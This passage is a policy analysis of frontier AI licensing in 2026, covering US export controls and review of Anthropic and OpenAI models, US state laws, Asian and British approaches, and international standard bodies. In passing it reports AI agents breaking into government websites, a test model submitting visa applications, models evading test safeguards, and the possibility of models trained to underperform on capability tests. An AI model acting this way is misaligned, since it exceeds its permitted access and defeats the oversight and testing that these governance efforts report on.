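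On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models, after Anthropic had trained a new filter, which the company said blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "a license is no longer required", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In a letter reported by DW, he linked the decision to Anthropic's promises, including one to look for and fix security risks. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown.

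For those 18 days, the United States had a real licensing requirement for two frontier models. It began after their release and legally covered only foreign users, but it worked as a recall because a company that cannot tell foreign users from American ones must block both.

### OpenAI waits for approval

OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were offline. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House Offices of the National Cyber Director and of Science and Technology Policy had asked the company to give the model only to government-approved partners. According to Axios, this was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch.

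OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on 26 June. According to Quartz (2026), access started with 20 partners, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access customer by customer. The company called the preview a "short-term step" towards wider availability and opposed such a process as a "long-term default", Fortune (2026) reports.

The government cleared GPT-5.6 for general release by 8 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) attributes the decision to further tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office, and to meetings between officials and the company. OpenAI had sent technical experts to Washington, where they stayed to answer questions.

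So the public waited about 12 days longer than OpenAI had intended. That is short compared with the average wait for a filing in Beijing, which officials there put at two months. But the delay came after partners had access and before the public did, and the June order sets no time limit for that stage. The agencies had not yet finished the voluntary framework, so OpenAI was following a request rather than a published procedure.

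### An unpublished framework and a public accord

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it. Two months later, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models the framework covers, who has access to the text, and whether a developer that takes part may share its models with foreign governments.

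On 29 September Trump signed an accord with AI chief executives, and this time the commitments were public. He has called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, hire an outside auditor and have a board committee review their compliance. Officials met the signatories on 3 December to set dates for these steps. The signatories were SpaceX (which owns xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each is to form an internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls should be in place by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have its board committee meet by then.

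Unlike the June order, the accord covers the behaviour of the model itself as well as misuse by customers. Its controls are supposed to keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. But each company hires its own auditor, and the White House statement sets out no consequence if the auditor finds a serious problem. Without one, the accord is closer to a duty of self-inspection than to a licence.

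Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force, as CBS News reported on 4 October in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which gave it until about 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology. It commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models, but did not discuss any new laws or rules.

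The task force's leaders also told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents. Its first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Emil Michael, a vice-chair of the task force and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, is building a system through which companies will report break-ins and failed safeguards. On 4 November he promised to publish all the laws and regulations that apply to American AI developers within a week or two, according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. The list would help companies, but it would only describe existing duties. By early December the task force's main public results were a charter, a warning and the dates for the accord, and it had not issued a rule that another government could adopt.

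### Does this amount to a licence?

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026), Conner makes the fullest argument that the voluntary review works like a licence. He accepts that no single step created a licensing system, but argues that together the steps let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. He reads the export controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer, and points out that OpenAI accepted limits on GPT-5.6 just two weeks after the controls began. The administration was already in court with Anthropic over an attempt to label the company a "supply chain risk", which gave Anthropic's competitors another reason to be careful.

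Developers might take part even without a threat. Reddy (2026), in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, an analysis written in India, notes that a developer can find out whether its model is covered only by asking, because the tests are classified. The government also helps choose which customers receive a model first, so taking part can bring commercial advantages. A developer could still stay out, betting that the government would not escalate, and make the framework irrelevant, but Reddy thinks this is unlikely after what happened to Anthropic.

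The review is still legally voluntary, because no statute requires anyone to take part. De Mooy strongly criticises the process in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) but accepts this point. An executive order cannot create new duties or penalties unless it relies on powers that Congress has already granted. She argues that to force a company to hand over a model, the government would have to use something like the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets it direct industry for national defence. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026), a briefing for members of Congress, also treats the review as voluntary and warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part.

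Of the companies' actions, OpenAI's handling of GPT-5.6 supports Conner most clearly. OpenAI had planned a general launch but staggered it because officials asked. It said publicly that it disliked the arrangement, yet still waited for their approval. That meets the definition of a de facto licence. OpenAI may also have hoped that cooperating would win it influence over the permanent rules, but its objection makes it hard to argue that it would have staggered the launch without the officials' request.

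Other releases are weaker evidence. Anthropic held Mythos back in April, before any order, so developers sometimes restrict a model for their own reasons. Fable 5 is a harder case for Conner. According to Anthropic, the US government helped test the model's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. If those tests had amounted to a licence, the company could have expected some protection from a recall three days after the launch. At that point, developers had no way to seek formal permission, and government testing did not provide permission or a guarantee.

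The Fable 5 case weakens the argument that participation is purely voluntary. No law required OpenAI to obey the White House, but the Commerce Department had just claimed a legal power that could take a competing product offline in an evening. A court might have rejected that claim, but even a company confident of winning would have had to weigh weeks without its best product against a short delay. The pressure to comply is strongest for a developer that has many foreign customers and no way to check who they are, as is true of most companies that sell access over the internet.

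The United States therefore had a de facto licence to release for at least one model in the summer of 2026. Whether this became settled practice is much less certain. Newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, were in use by early December, according to thezvi's newsletter *AI #197*. But the government's terms for reviewing such models are secret, and it is unclear how the arrangement would work for an open-weight model, which can't be switched off after release. Developers' lawyers have begun to plan for the review. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advised companies to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days.

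### A standard that other countries cannot read

If Canada wanted to accept an American clearance instead of testing a model itself, it would need to know which dangers the Americans had tested for, what result they considered safe, and whether the version on sale was the one they had tested. For GPT-5.6, it could learn from the press that CAISI tested the model and that the model was cleared. It could not be sure which authority to ask about the next model, because White House offices made the request, CAISI ran the tests, and the June order assigns the NSA to decide which models are covered.

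Other governments cannot copy the framework for the same reason. Anyone can read the risks and pass marks in China's standard for chatbots, or the threshold and deadlines in European law. The published American order sets out the parts of a framework, but not the scores or the procedure needed to make it work. Other governments can learn little from American experience either, because days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models, according to De Mooy.

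Some secrecy is reasonable. Attackers could learn what to try from a detailed test of hacking ability, and a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them to escape coverage. De Mooy accepts that some technical details should stay classified, but wants the government to publish the categories of dangerous capability and the standard of evidence. She points to export controls on encryption. For decades the government published the key lengths above which its rules applied, so companies could tell whether they needed a licence, but it kept its methods of assessment secret.

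The June order does not specify when the 30 days start, what would justify an extension or what happens when time runs out. De Mooy proposes that a developer be free to release the model when the period expires, unless the government cites a legal power to restrict it and gives its reasons in writing. She would also let the developer appeal to another authority. When she wrote in August, about 100 organisations had early access, and the government had not published the criteria for choosing them. Conner warns that a president could secretly approve one party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and refuse the other, or hold back a competitor of a company in which his family had invested. There is no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would have difficulty detecting it.

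Foreign users also bear the risk of American decisions in which they have no say. When Anthropic turned off its models in June because of a dispute with the US government, customers everywhere lost access. Conner's question about sharing models with foreign governments matters even more for an international standard. Anthropic had let the UK's AI Security Institute test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. If the framework prevents such arrangements, other countries can't read the American test or run their own before a model comes out, so they must either trust the US government or restrict the model at home.

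### State laws and the $10^{26}$ threshold

The federal government reviews models in private, but the states have acted through public rules. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It sets a compute threshold, and its fuller duties apply only to developers that also had revenue above 500 million dollars in the previous year. Ball and Ramakrishnan allowed for this kind of hybrid. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models in-house. These summaries cover part of the period before release, which the Chinese filing leaves out.

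New York nearly adopted a stronger law. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban would not have been a licence, because the developer would have judged the risk first, but it would have given the state grounds to go to court over a release. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that the legislature amend it. The amended version drops the ban and follows California's text much more closely, but it keeps a shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents, 72 hours, and adds a duty to register with the state.

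The table shows how the main American texts define the models or developers they cover.

| Text | Trigger | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order, 2023 (rescinded) | $10^{26}$ FLOP | Report training plans and test results to the federal government |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 (vetoed) | $10^{26}$ FLOP and training cost above 100 million dollars | Safety plan, means of shutting the model down, outside audits |
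| California's SB 53, 2025 | $10^{26}$ FLOP; fuller duties above 500 million dollars in revenue | Publish a safety framework, report incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act as first passed, 2025 | $10^{26}$ FLOP and training cost above 100 million dollars | Safety plan, no unreasonably risky release |
| New York's RAISE Act as amended, 2026 | As in SB 53 | Much as in SB 53, plus registration |
| Federal order, June 2026 | Classified test of cyber capabilities | Voluntary access for up to 30 days |
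| Draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, 2026 | $10^{26}$ FLOP | Transparency, independent audits, security tests |

The $10^{26}$ threshold passed from Biden's order to California's vetoed bill. The first version of New York's bill took both the threshold and the cost test from the California bill, and the amended version took California's later definitions. The federal draft uses the same figure. The threshold is still in use although the order that introduced it is no longer in force, which is fairly good evidence that legislators copy existing text. They have less evidence that $10^{26}$ is the right threshold. By Epoch AI's estimates, it excludes even the Chinese open-weight models that anyone in California can download.

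States have also started to legislate on outside audits. California passed laws on AI auditors in September 2026, and Illinois will require audits from 2028. The federal accord also relies on auditors, so the same firms may work under several sets of rules. An audit can support a licensing system by giving the authority a report it could not produce itself.

SB 53 contains a small example of how one authority can recognise another's rules. California's emergency services office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose standards for reporting incidents are at least as strict as the state's. A developer can then follow the federal version instead. California could accept Michael's reporting system if it comes with published standards, but it would have difficulty accepting a document that the federal government keeps secret.

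### Preemption, the bills and the new Congress

The administration has tried to limit state AI laws, but an executive order cannot cancel them. That requires either a statute from Congress that overrides them, known as preemption, or a court ruling that strikes them down. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. A bipartisan draft released in June 2026 would create a federal framework and temporarily preempt certain state AI laws, according to Pillsbury (2026). The draft appears to be the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which uses California's compute threshold and could replace some of California's rules.

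Meanwhile the Justice Department has joined a lawsuit by xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, which is not a frontier-safety law. On 5 November 2026 the department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that this group takes over the work of an AI task force set up in January and coordinates the department's civil lawsuits on AI. It will also advise on legislation that promotes the technology "without burdensome regulation". Until a court or Congress acts, developers must follow state laws as well as whatever they have agreed with Washington.

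Several federal bills would write the review into law or add to it. The Center for American Progress describes the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to address some of the problems it identifies. It wants Congress to let the president temporarily restrict a dangerous model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. An AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders when it receives a report of a serious incident. According to the Congressional Research Service, the basic choice for Congress is whether to keep the voluntary approach or require tests of certain models before release.

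Support for a statute is broader than the dispute over Trump's methods suggests. On the day of the shutdown, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since published a five-part proposal for legislation. The task force is less keen on leaving the matter to Congress. Michael warned in November that without a framework the country would get "535 legislators writing a piece of regulation that could kill the industry".

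The elections of November 2026 did not directly alter the review, because it rests on presidential orders and export law, and Trump's term runs until January 2029. They do affect the bills, since any that the outgoing Congress has not passed lapse when the new one convenes on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors have to start again. The new committees can demand the August framework and question the officials who cleared GPT-5.6. But Trump can publish, rewrite or drop the framework without a vote in Congress. If he vetoes a licensing bill, Congress can enact it only with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber.

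## South Korea, India, Japan and the United Kingdom: four answers outside the three largest powers

South Korea, India, Japan and the United Kingdom have large economies and experienced civil services, but they depend heavily on AI models trained in the United States and China. None requires a licence for a frontier model, although India required one for two weeks in 2024. South Korea has a rule for frontier models, but its government said that no model was covered when the rule took effect. Japan passed a law without penalties, and the UK government has promised a law but not yet introduced it.

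### South Korea: a frontier rule with nothing to apply to

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, mainly promotes the industry but adds some safety duties. Officials called its duties for frontier AI a world first (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*), although the European Union's had applied since August 2025.

Those duties are in Article 32. As ZDNet Korea's *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로* (2026) explains, the article covers an AI system only if it meets all three of these conditions:

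- its training used at least $10^{26}$ FLOP;
- it uses the most advanced AI technology;
- it could have broad and serious effects on life, physical safety or fundamental rights.

The company responsible must then identify, assess and reduce the system's risks, set up a way to monitor and handle accidents, and send the results to the science minister. The company does not need the minister's approval to release the system.

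In January 2026 the science ministry believed that no model in South Korea or abroad met the conditions. Its view of foreign models is surprising, because Epoch AI had estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took several times $10^{26}$ FLOP to train. The ministry may have lacked official figures, or may have thought that no model trained with that much compute met the other two conditions. Those conditions require judgement, so a developer above the compute threshold can still argue that the article does not apply to it.

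The threshold is well out of reach for most Korean developers. In July 2026 the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told President Lee Jae-myung that the government was giving each company in its national model programme 753 of Nvidia's B200 chips, according to 서 (2026), in *李대통령 "미토스 접근 막힌다고 보고 대비해야"*. If each chip performs about $10^{15}$ useful operations a second, reaching the threshold would take

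$$\frac{10^{26}}{753 \times 10^{15}} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{8} \text{ seconds},$$

or about four years. Bae thought that 10,000 chips would be enough to match Anthropic's Mythos, and on the same assumption they would reach the threshold in under four months. These are rough figures, since the companies also have chips of their own. But they fit the ministry's statement, reported in ZDNet Korea's *시행 두 달만 재정비 나선 AI기본법* (2026), that in practice no Korean company was covered.

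The South Korean government may soon pay for the first Korean model subject to safety reporting. It plans to spend 4.7 trillion won (3.5 billion dollars) on a frontier model from March 2027, partly by investing state money in the project, according to The Standard's *South Korea plans to develop US$3.5 billion frontier AI model* (2026). The science ministry would then both sponsor the model and receive its safety report.

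Foreign companies with no office in South Korea must appoint a domestic representative if they had total revenue of at least one trillion won (662 million dollars) in the previous year, AI revenue of at least ten billion won, or an average of a million daily users in the country. Those previously fined for disobeying the ministry's orders must also appoint one, according to *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide from the US Commerce Department's International Trade Administration. The representative submits the Article 32 report, and the law treats the representative's violations as the company's own, as the lawyer Lee Soo-kyung explains in *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?* (2026). By August 2026 only Anthropic had registered a representative, and the ministry was preparing to press the others, according to ZDNet Korea's *국내 대리인 신고 '앤트로픽'뿐* (2026).

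They risked only small fines. Failing to appoint a representative carries a flat fine of 20 million won, and no fine under the act can exceed 30 million won, or about 20,300 dollars. Chambers' *Korea releases draft enforcement decree of the AI Framework Act* lists only three grounds for a fine: failing to tell users in advance that they are dealing with AI, failing to appoint a representative, and disobeying a corrective order. A developer that ignored Article 32 would therefore first receive an order, and would pay a fine only if it ignored that too. For a company with annual turnover of one trillion won, the European maximum of 3% would be 30 billion won, a thousand times the Korean limit.

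During a grace period of at least a year, the ministry is generally not investigating or fining anyone unless AI has caused serious social harm, such as a death. There is no public sign that it has used this exception. Companies can ask the ministry whether their service counts as "high-impact" AI, a separate category for sensitive uses such as medicine and hiring. The ministry had received only about ten requests by September, according to Seoul Shinmun's *생명·안전 침해 땐 ‘AI 책임’ 부과* (2026).

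Some critics considered the act too strict, others too weak. The Washington think tank ITIF, in *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), called duties based on compute thresholds blunt, and CCIA (2025), an association of American technology companies, raised "serious concerns" about the draft decree that fills in the details. *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite*, a commentary published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, called the result "largely an empty shell". That description fits Article 32 in its first year, but the article could be useful later because the reporting channel already exists and the government can change the threshold.

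In March 2026 the ministry suggested replacing the compute threshold with a test of actual danger. A bill that opposition members introduced in August goes further and would let the state designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety, according to 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지*. This could be the basis for a licence, depending on what "manage" comes to mean. Safety is a small part of the legislature's work on AI, however. OhmyNews' *쏟아지는 AI 입법에* (2026) reports that members had introduced 477 bills mentioning AI by October, and that the government's advisers classed 15 of them as being about safety and trust.

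### India: permission required for two weeks

On 1 March 2024 India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology told online platforms to get its explicit permission before offering "under-tested" or "unreliable" AI models to Indian users, and to label such models as fallible. On its face this was a licensing requirement for releasing models, with no compute threshold to limit it to the largest ones.

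The advisory followed an answer about Prime Minister Narendra Modi that Google's Gemini chatbot gave a journalist weeks before a national election (Internet Governance Project, *Unpacking India's new AI advisory*, 2024). Like the Chinese authorities, the ministry was therefore worried about political speech and false information. Unlike the Chinese standard for chatbots, the advisory set no test. According to IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI*, it did not define "untested" or "Indian Internet". A company could not tell whether a new version of an approved chatbot needed fresh permission, or what evidence would satisfy an official.

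Start-up founders objected at once. Aravind Srinivas, the chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, called the advisory a "bad move by India", according to IPRMENTLAW (2024). On 15 March the ministry replaced it with a version that dropped the permission requirement and a duty to send status reports, but kept the labels. There is no public record of the ministry granting or refusing permission in those two weeks.

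In *India's Nimble AI Approach*, Nachiappan (2024) takes the withdrawal as evidence of the government's agility. The government did correct its mistake quickly, but it dropped the requirement altogether when it could have limited it to a few powerful models. In November 2025 the ministry published the India AI Governance Guidelines, which rely on existing laws and voluntary measures and do not call for a separate AI statute, so India has no duties specific to frontier AI to enforce.

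### Japan: a law to encourage AI

Japan came closer to adopting the European approach than its eventual law suggests. In early 2024 the government signalled that it favoured strong regulation, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, and officials considered following the European model. Companies and some government leaders warned that this could stifle innovation. Others worried that voluntary guidelines alone could not deal with the risks, according to Bird & Bird's *Japan's New AI Act*.

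The compromise was the AI Promotion Act, which imposes very few obligations. Japan's parliament passed it on 28 May 2025, and it took full effect that September. It sets out principles, creates a strategy headquarters in the cabinet and requires a national AI plan. It contains no licensing or registration requirement and no compute threshold. The government can study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and advise companies on what to do, but White & Case's *Japan’s first AI legislation becomes law* confirms that the act has no monetary penalties.

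The government openly said that it was responding to low investment in AI and slow adoption by Japanese companies and consumers. Ministers wanted Japan to become the world's "most AI-friendly country", and Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* explains that they deliberately avoided strict rules and penalties for that reason. The Montreal institute attributes the change partly to a growing view in major countries that strict rules were a barrier to innovation, which suggests that a retreat from such rules can spread between countries through the same mechanisms as the rules themselves.

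Japan has continued to work on safety through advice and testing. Its national plan of December 2025 would expand its AI safety institute to about 200 staff, according to the consultancy TIMEWELL. Guidelines for businesses issued in March 2026 cover AI agents for the first time. An institute of that size could assess frontier models, but it would need developers' cooperation to see them before release.

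### The United Kingdom: expert testers without legal powers

The British proposal was the closest of the four to a law written only for frontier developers. Before the July 2024 election, the Labour Party promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary, had said that Labour would legally require AI companies to share test data, according to Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*. The new government repeated the aim in its first legislative programme but did not name a bill. Conservatives complained of a "mystery bill that creates months of uncertainty", quoted in The Stack's *King's Speech*.

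*International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) reported the conclusions of an expert meeting in Oxford on how such a law could treat foreign companies. The law would cover companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the United Kingdom, wherever they were based. British authorities would accept credible assurances from foreign regulators where they could, and step in directly only in an emergency. Developers of open-weight models would get free tests and safety certificates to encourage them to take part.

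Two years later there was still no bill. IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* (2026) notes that the government's programme of 13 May 2026 did not include one. DLA Piper's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026) says AI appeared in other measures, including a bill that would let companies test new products under relaxed rules. In September Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The committee can demand a reply from ministers but cannot make them legislate.

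The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute is probably the most experienced government tester of frontier models outside the United States, but no law requires developers to give it their models. It could test Moonshot's Kimi K3 without permission because the weights were public, but it got access to Anthropic's Fable 5 before launch only because Anthropic agreed. If the institute found something alarming in an unreleased model, it could warn the developer and British ministers but not delay the release.

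### Why none of them kept a licence

All four governments hope to build their own AI industries, and this is the motive with the strongest evidence. Bae wrote in September 2026 that slowing down was "an entirely different matter" for a country that was already ahead than for one catching up, according to The Korea Times' *Korea cannot afford to slow down AI development* (2026). His ministry's budget plan for 2027 reflects the same priorities, with more than six trillion won for AI performance and infrastructure and less than 30 billion for safety and trust, a ratio of 224 to one. *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데* (박, 2026) attributes these figures to a member of the governing party. India's cabinet approved a programme of more than 100 billion rupees for AI computing and home-grown models on 7 March 2024, between the two advisories.

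Dependence on foreign models has had the same effect. When the US government restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, South Korea's leaders concluded mainly that the country needed its own models, rather than its own tests of foreign models before relying on them. Lee said the country should prepare as if its access to Mythos would be cut off. Ha Jung-woo, who leads the president's AI strategy council, warned that the export controls could return at any time (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*). Dependence also weakens regulators, because a developer that dislikes a national licence can choose not to offer its models in that country, which would hurt local businesses more than the developer.

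American trade pressure is harder to assess. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered unfair to American technology companies. That November South Korea promised in a joint statement on trade that its digital rules, including those for online platforms, would not discriminate against American firms. Neither the threat nor the promise was about frontier AI. The most direct evidence in the four cases is a February 2025 Guardian report that British ministers had delayed their AI bill to stay in line with the Trump administration, but the report relied on unnamed Labour sources.

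In South Korea, the timing suggests that American lobbying had limited influence. The draft decree of September 2025 raised the possibility of a grace period, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, and CCIA sent its objections a month later. The compute threshold remained despite ITIF's criticism. The Commerce Department's guide for American exporters describes the Korean system as "flexible" and explains how to comply with it. Fear of a trade dispute may still have discouraged stricter proposals before anyone published them, which would leave little evidence.

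Limited administrative capacity explains the Indian case better than the British one. The Indian ministry demanded permission but had no procedure for granting it. The United Kingdom had the testers and detailed advice but still did not legislate, so expertise is not enough if the government does not want to use it. Many countries lack that expertise too. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed 24 countries on public information up to August 2026 and found that most were better prepared institutionally than for technical testing and compliance checks. Fewer than 30% (at most seven) had reasonably settled arrangements for reporting incidents.

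### Other adopters in 2025 and 2026

Australia may become the first of these middle-sized powers to pass a demanding frontier AI law. In September 2026, OpenAI told the Australian government that an AI agent had broken into government websites. The government considered the disclosure inadequate, and in November it announced plans to require independent assessments and incident reports from frontier developers. A dedicated regulator would oversee these requirements. The government has not yet decided which models the law would cover or when it would take effect.

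Vietnam's AI law and Kazakhstan's November 2025 AI law do not appear to include a separate duty for frontier models. Brazil's bill includes one, but it cannot take effect until the lower house also approves it.

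## Who would write a common standard

A country that wants frontier models assessed, as Australia now does, has to decide what to test and what result is good enough. If every country decides separately, developers will face different tests for the same model, and countries with few experts may be unable to test it at all. A common standard would avoid this, but its author would need access to models before release and people who can examine them. It would also need influence over the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are, and a way to penalize refusal. FATF writes rules and rates countries on them, and banks penalize countries that rate poorly. No body working on AI has that combination of rules, ratings and penalties.

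| Body | Members | Access to unreleased models | Power to punish | Output specific to frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC | National standards bodies, including the American and Chinese ones | None | None | None; a general standard for managing AI |
| European standards committees | 34 national standards bodies | None | None, but EU fines can back their standards | None completed |
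| Network of AI institutes | Ten founding members, including the US, the UK and the EU but not China | Some members, if developers agree | None | Joint test exercises |
| OECD | 38 mostly rich countries, not China | None | None | A questionnaire for developers |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | 40 experts; all UN members | None | None | A brief on loss of human control |
| Pax Silica | The United States and its partners in the chip supply chain | None | Possibly, through chip supplies | None known |
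| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 signatories at its launch, led by China | None known | None known | None known |

### The formal standards bodies

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint committee on AI, in which national standards bodies vote on drafts. Its best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, which sets out how an organisation should manage its AI. To certify a company, an auditor checks that it has assessed the risks, put someone in charge of them and kept records. A developer could be certified without any outsider testing whether its model can break into a power company's computers.

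ISO and IEC standards have some backing in trade law. Members of the World Trade Organization must normally base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. But that rule covers goods, so it applies more clearly to a robot than to a model that customers use over the internet. ISO standards also commonly take about three years to write, and developers replace their best models several times in that period.

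The European committees, CEN and CENELEC, have a stronger legal position. If the Commission accepts one of their standards, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching part of the AI Act. In May 2023 the Commission asked them for AI standards by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and in October 2025 they adopted emergency measures to finish the main standards by the end of 2026. The delay was one reason the Act's duties for high-risk systems were postponed. The request concerned those systems, so meeting the deadline would not have produced a test for frontier models. The code of practice, which covers frontier models, took less than a year, partly because its independent chairs did not need the votes of 34 national bodies.

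### The bodies that test, collect reports or advise

The government institutes that test models cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States as members. In its first year, the members ran joint exercises in which several institutes tested the same models, first in different languages and then as agents. A common standard requires this work because two laboratories can get different scores from the same model if they phrase the questions differently or give it different tools.

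The network has the most relevant expertise of any body in the table, but it cannot require developers to give it access to their models. Its British member gets access to unreleased models only when developers agree, and its American member, CAISI, has reportedly been under orders since June to stop publishing its assessments.

A claim that Washington wanted to review new models before British evaluators did remains unconfirmed. The June executive order does not mention British evaluators, but if they counted as trusted partners, they would receive a model only after the American review. This order of review would do little harm if the British still had time for their own tests. If the United States could forbid those tests, however, the network would have to rely on one member's findings about the most important models.

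The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries, collects reports from AI developers on how they find and reduce risks. It opened its reporting framework in February 2025 to monitor a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI, which the G7 governments had agreed on in 2023. Companies answer a questionnaire, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Taking part is voluntary, and nobody tests the models to check the answers. The questionnaire could still become a common form for the reports that governments now ask for separately.

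The United Nations has the widest membership but the least access to AI companies. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who began a three-year term on 12 February 2026 (Mills, 2026, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*). On 21 September the panel published its first thematic brief, on AI safety and the risk of losing human control. WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, encouraged AI companies and safety institutes to help inform the panel's work. The panel can summarise evidence but cannot require companies to supply it. Governments are meant to discuss its findings at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting that has no power to make rules.

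### Rival coalitions

Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025, aims to make Western supply chains for AI and semiconductors less dependent on China. Its partners include Japan and South Korea, whose companies make memory chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition could refuse chips to a developer or country that ignored a safety standard, a heavier penalty than any other body in the table could arrange. But there is no public sign that it has attached safety conditions to supplies.

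China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and Mills reports that 29 countries had signed up when it launched a year later. The organization gives China a forum that the United States does not lead, but it has no known tests or rules for frontier models.

The two governments also disagree about the United Nations. According to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), President Trump told the General Assembly in September that Washington would oppose any "globalist scheme of control". After meeting Xi Jinping, he agreed to a hotline for dangerous incidents but ruled out closer cooperation, saying "I would rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for coordinated technical standards and a global framework based on consensus. He also criticised "exclusive small circles" in technology, a reference to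 Pax Silica.

China risks little by taking its position while the United States blocks any such framework, so the position is weak evidence that Beijing would let foreign inspectors test a Chinese model. The American position is easier to take at face value because it matches the administration's secret, voluntary review at home.

Singapore and Australia belong to Pax Silica, but both have called for the kind of international institution that Washington opposes. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, suggested a UN framework convention on AI safeguards, modeled on the climate treaty.

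The G7 discussed a narrower arrangement in June, days after the American export controls had taken Anthropic's newest models offline. Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* describes a "trusted partners" scheme that would let other countries or companies use restricted American models to improve their cyber defences. Such access could reward governments for adopting a standard. But the leaders discussed the scheme as a way around the controls, and there is no public sign that they attached a common safety test to it.

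### The Call for Control of September 2026

On 21 September 2026 the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched an appeal at UN headquarters in New York. The text, published as President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), cites recent cases of AI systems getting around test safeguards and breaking into real systems. It has three demands:

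- companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks;
- governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can get trusted evaluations;
- UN members should explore creating an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

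The call would make testing mandatory, but it does not propose licensing or name anyone who could stop a release after a bad result. Hindustan Times (2026) points out that the call is not binding, creates no agency and leaves the capability thresholds undefined. Governments that prefer publication, registration or prior approval could all sign it, which helps explain why it attracted such a varied group.

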